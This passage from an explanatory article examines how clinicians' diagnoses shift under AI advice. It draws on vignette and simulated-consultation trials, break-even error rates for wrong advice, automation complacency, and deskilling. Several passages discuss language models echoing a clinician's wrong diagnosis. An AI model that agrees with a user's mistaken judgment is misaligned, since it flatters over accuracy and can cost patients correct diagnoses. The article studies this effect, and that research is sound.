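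The trial would have to count both the mistakes that clinicians correct and the right diagnoses they abandon, and the second count needs more cases. If clinicians corrected 13% of their mistakes after agreement, as in the melanoma study, and 30% after criticism, the trial would need about 88 initial mistakes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they abandoned 7% of right diagnoses after agreement and 12% after criticism, it would need about 535 right diagnoses in each condition for the same chance. With clinicians starting out right 70% of the time, three conditions would need nearly 2,300 cases, or about 380 clinicians with six cases each. The true number would be higher because answers from the same clinician resemble each other. A trial with 50 or 70 physicians could therefore show that criticism corrects mistakes but miss the harm it does to right diagnoses.

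Researchers should also record what clinicians do after the reply, such as which questions they return to ask. A critical assistant that prompts a doctor to re-examine the patient's ankles has helped, even if she needs another test before changing her diagnosis. Researchers would need to check that this assistant kept criticising, because if it began agreeing with doctors, the two assistants would look equally good.

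A follow-up with real patients could compare a critic with an independent second opinion, so that no assistant is asked to agree with a mistake. It would need a better measure than the quality of the notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used such a measure in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients, then assessed the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. A physician who examined the woman in the invented case would see her swollen ankles even if the notes left them out.

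## How far do these results carry over to everyday practice?

In a vignette, the doctor in the invented case would have read about the pillows and the swollen ankles no matter how sure he was of pneumonia. In a real consultation, what a doctor suspects affects which facts he collects, and so which facts reach the AI.

### What doctors suspect and what they ask

Doctors' first ideas are often wrong. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, a study of primary care patients with chest pain, only 51% of doctors' guesses in the first minutes matched the diagnosis a year later. In the earlier calculation, the doctor was right 70% of the time, and agreement from a model that copied her half the time raised the chance that she was right to 81%. If she started at 51%, the same agreement would raise her chance only to about 65%, even if we generously assume that the model is still right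 85% of the time with so few facts.

A doctor's early ideas can affect the final diagnosis. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which general practitioners who hadn't mentioned cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end. In the paper's own study, 34 GPs consulted with actors playing patients. As soon as the GP typed in the reason for the visit, a program listed possible diagnoses based on the patient's age, sex and risk factors. The GPs' working diagnoses were right 58% of the time with the list and 50% without it. The program produced the list before the GP had recorded any opinion, so it could not simply repeat her own diagnosis.

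Without the program, about three-quarters of the GPs wrote their notes only after the patient had left. Kostopoulou and colleagues warn that such notes tend to fit the final diagnosis. A language model given these notes would receive the same kind of one-sided summary as in the pneumonia case.

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, measured how physicians' certainty affects their search for information. In their second experiment, 248 British family physicians read a short description, gave a diagnosis, rated their certainty from 0 to 10, and could then request up to seven more facts. With each extra point of certainty, physicians requested about 8% fewer facts, and their odds of changing the diagnosis were about a third lower. These physicians lost nothing by stopping early because the extra facts were deliberately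 uninformative, but in practice stopping early could seriously harm a patient.

Half of these cases came with a list of 12 possible diagnoses, which usually included the physician's own. Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that physicians were using the list to validate their first idea, so they recruited a new group and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among physicians who had named that diagnosis, 9.4% changed their minds when it was on the list, 18.9% when it was missing, and 18.0% when there was no list.

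This study is some of the best evidence that a computer's agreement makes physicians keep their first diagnosis. It didn't test false confirmation, because the listed diagnosis was the one the description pointed to. The researchers also didn't randomly assign physicians to the two versions of the list, and physicians always saw the case without a list first. Physicians requested about the same number of facts in all three conditions, so agreement seems to have affected their conclusions more than how much they asked.

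### Physicians who had to ask

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a language model assistant in conversations of this kind. Thirteen family physicians in the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, a version of GPT-4o that answered only what the physician asked. It gave examination findings on request but refused requests for scans and laboratory tests. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases and randomly assigned the assistant to some of the consultations. The assistant, built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, listened to the conversation and displayed a changing list of likely diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do.

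Physicians submitted up to three diagnoses per patient. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, they included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). They ranked it first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about half a minute longer with the assistant.

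After adjustment, physicians made the same mistake as the assistant 17 points more often when they could see its wrong suggestion (plausible range −3 to 37), which is the sign of overreliance described earlier.

The assistant had only the information that the physician's questions brought out. Its leading diagnosis was wrong in 36% of the consultations where physicians could see its advice and 39% of those where they couldn't, so its suggested questions, which could have improved the conversation, seem to have done little to make its diagnoses more accurate.

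The assistant seemed to help by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and to do harm by 8 points on the easiest. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact. The researchers judged a case's difficulty by how well physicians without the assistant had done on it, and each case had only about three such consultations. A case that three physicians happened to get right would look easy, and the physicians with the assistant would then look worse by comparison.

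The simulation probably overstates the benefit in an ordinary clinic, because its cases were harder than usual and the physicians couldn't look anything up. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### How often can the advice be wrong?

Suppose sound advice adds G points to a clinician's accuracy, wrong advice removes L points, and a share e of the advice is wrong. The net effect is

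(1 − e)G − eL.

This is zero when e equals G / (G + L), the break-even share. Above it, clinicians would do better without the AI.

The simulation allows a rough estimate of G and L because the assistant also produced suggestions in consultations where physicians couldn't see them. The next table counts the correct first diagnoses. The researchers published how often first diagnoses matched the assistant's suggestions, and the other figures are calculated by subtraction, assuming that a first diagnosis was correct if it matched a correct suggestion.

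| Assistant's leading suggestion | Physician right, suggestion hidden | Physician right, suggestion visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | G = 17.6 points |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | L = 18.0 points |

Gains and losses would cancel out if about 49% of suggestions were wrong (17.6 / (17.6 + 18.0)). The visible suggestions were wrong 36% of the time, so the calculated net gain is 4.7 points.

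That calculation treats every diagnosis as equally important. If losing a correct diagnosis to wrong advice counts twice as much as gaining one from sound advice, the break-even share falls to 33%, and the assistant would have done slightly more harm than good.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Net effect | Net effect if losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +15.9 points | +15.0 points |
| 10% | +14.1 | +12.3 |
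| 36% (as in the simulation) | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 50% | −0.2 | −9.2 |

With so few consultations, the break-even share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The comparison also isn't fully randomized, because the assistant's questions may have affected which of its suggestions turned out right.

The break-even share of wrong advice varies by study. It is about 43% in the melanoma readings, although that figure includes whatever clinicians gained from a second look. It is near 20% in Jabbour's heatmap trial, if one treats the standard model as sound advice and the biased model as wrong advice. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research on automation in general, which suggests that an aid may be worse than none once its reliability drops below 70% to 75%, that is, once more than 25% to 30% of its advice is wrong.

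The share of wrong advice at which an assistant stops helping depends on how accurate clinicians are without it. If they would get nearly every case right alone, correct advice can raise their accuracy only slightly, while wrong advice can lower it a lot. If correct advice raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 40, the assistant would do net harm once more than 11% of its advice was wrong. Everyday cases are easier than those in most trials, so an assistant probably has to be more reliable there to help, though those cases should also be easier for it.

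Few studies report separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, counted 13 that did.

### Why planted errors don't measure harm

When researchers plant errors in half of the advice, they set the error rate themselves. Their results show how susceptible clinicians are to a wrong recommendation. The harm to patients also depends on how often clinicians receive one in practice, which such a trial can't measure.

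In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, physicians whose AI advice was wrong half the time scored 14 points lower than those given flawless advice. If G is the number of points physicians gain from correct advice and L is the number they lose from wrong advice, both compared with no AI, this gap equals the share of wrong advice times G + L, so G + L was about 28. If only one recommendation in twenty had been wrong and physicians had been equally susceptible, they would have scored about 1.4 points lower than with flawless advice. Whether they would have done better with no AI depends on how the 28 points divide. If G is 20 and L is 8, AI advice lowers the average score when more than 71% of it is wrong, but if G is 8 and L is 20, the threshold is 29%. The trial can't show which is closer because it had no unassisted group.

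The study planted so many errors for a good reason. If only one in twenty recommendations had been flawed, its 44 physicians would have seen about 13 flawed recommendations in total, even if all of them had received AI advice, and that is too few to learn much from.

A hospital also can't assume that its own system is rarely wrong. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted to warn of sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily notice such a pattern. The program wasn't a language model, but the GPT-4o assistant in the simulation was wrong more than a third of the time even though no one had planted errors.

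### Newer models and rarer errors

Many of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, because recruiting physicians, grading their answers and publishing the results takes longer than developing the next model. Newer models make fewer diagnostic errors, and some echo a clinician's wrong diagnosis much less than GPT-4o did. Both changes should reduce e and make an AI's agreement more informative.

However, rarer errors may be harder to notice. Doctors who have seen an assistant be right a hundred times may stop checking it, and L would then grow as e shrinks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* calls this complacency. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are juggling several tasks and they are near the end of a shift.

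Experiments outside medicine give mixed support to the idea that people catch fewer errors when a system is more reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 students and members of the public chose between unmanned vehicles with advice that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Overall, the two groups did not differ clearly in how often they rejected wrong advice. But among people who saw a detailed account of how the system reached its scores, those with the less reliable system rejected 76% of its wrong advice, compared with 65% for those with the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the more reliable system examined the details less closely.

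Believing that an AI is accurate may be enough to make people accept its errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same face. The AI was right about 93% of the time throughout, but the screen gave its accuracy as 95% in some rounds and 70% in others. When the AI was wrong, people's odds of answering correctly were about 1.4 times as high when the screen said 70% as when it said 95%. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse with the 70% figure.

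People also overlook things because they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), image labellers missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common, and in one experiment they missed more than half when 10% of the images contained one. But the labellers were looking for targets, and a doctor reading a fluent AI answer may not be looking for errors at all.

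None of these experiments tested clinicians with language models of different error rates, so the claim that doctors will overlook a better model's errors more often remains a conjecture. Even if it is true, it probably wouldn't cancel the benefit of a better model. Doctors can lose only the diagnoses they would have got right on their own, which in the simulation were 30% of the cases in which the assistant was wrong. If the assistant were wrong in 10% of consultations and doctors followed all its mistakes, the net gain would still be about 13 points, compared with 4.7 at the simulation's error rate. The conjecture matters more for the few patients whom the model misdiagnoses, because their doctors would be less likely to catch the mistake.

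### Who took part, and for how long

The physicians in these trials were volunteers, usually a few dozen per trial, who knew they were being studied. The 13 in the simulation had a median age of 30 and had to be comfortable with a web application and a voice interface. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that physicians who know they are in a study may think more analytically than usual. If so, the trials would understate how readily busy doctors accept an answer. But a wrong answer on a vignette harms no patient, which could make participants less careful.

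Clinicians also differ in how they respond to AI advice more than any one trial suggests. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept a right answer against wrong advice 86% of the time (487 of 569), but accepted right advice that contradicted their mistake only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384). The melanoma clinicians kept their right answers 56% of the time and accepted right advice 55% of the time. An assistant would have helped or harmed the dermatologists very little. With groups this different, a hospital can't assume that either set of figures applies to its own staff. Some regions have almost no data. Sánchez searched in Spanish and Portuguese as well as English and found no eligible study from Latin America.

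Most trials also lasted a few hours, while doctors may use an assistant for years. Sánchez summarises a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera). In the three months before their centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations without AI. In the three months afterwards, the figure for examinations without AI was 22.4%. The researchers didn't randomize, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop.

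If the loss of skill is real and also affects diagnosis, trials among regular users would overstate an assistant's benefit, because these doctors would have become worse at diagnosing without it. They would also start with more wrong working diagnoses for the AI to confirm.
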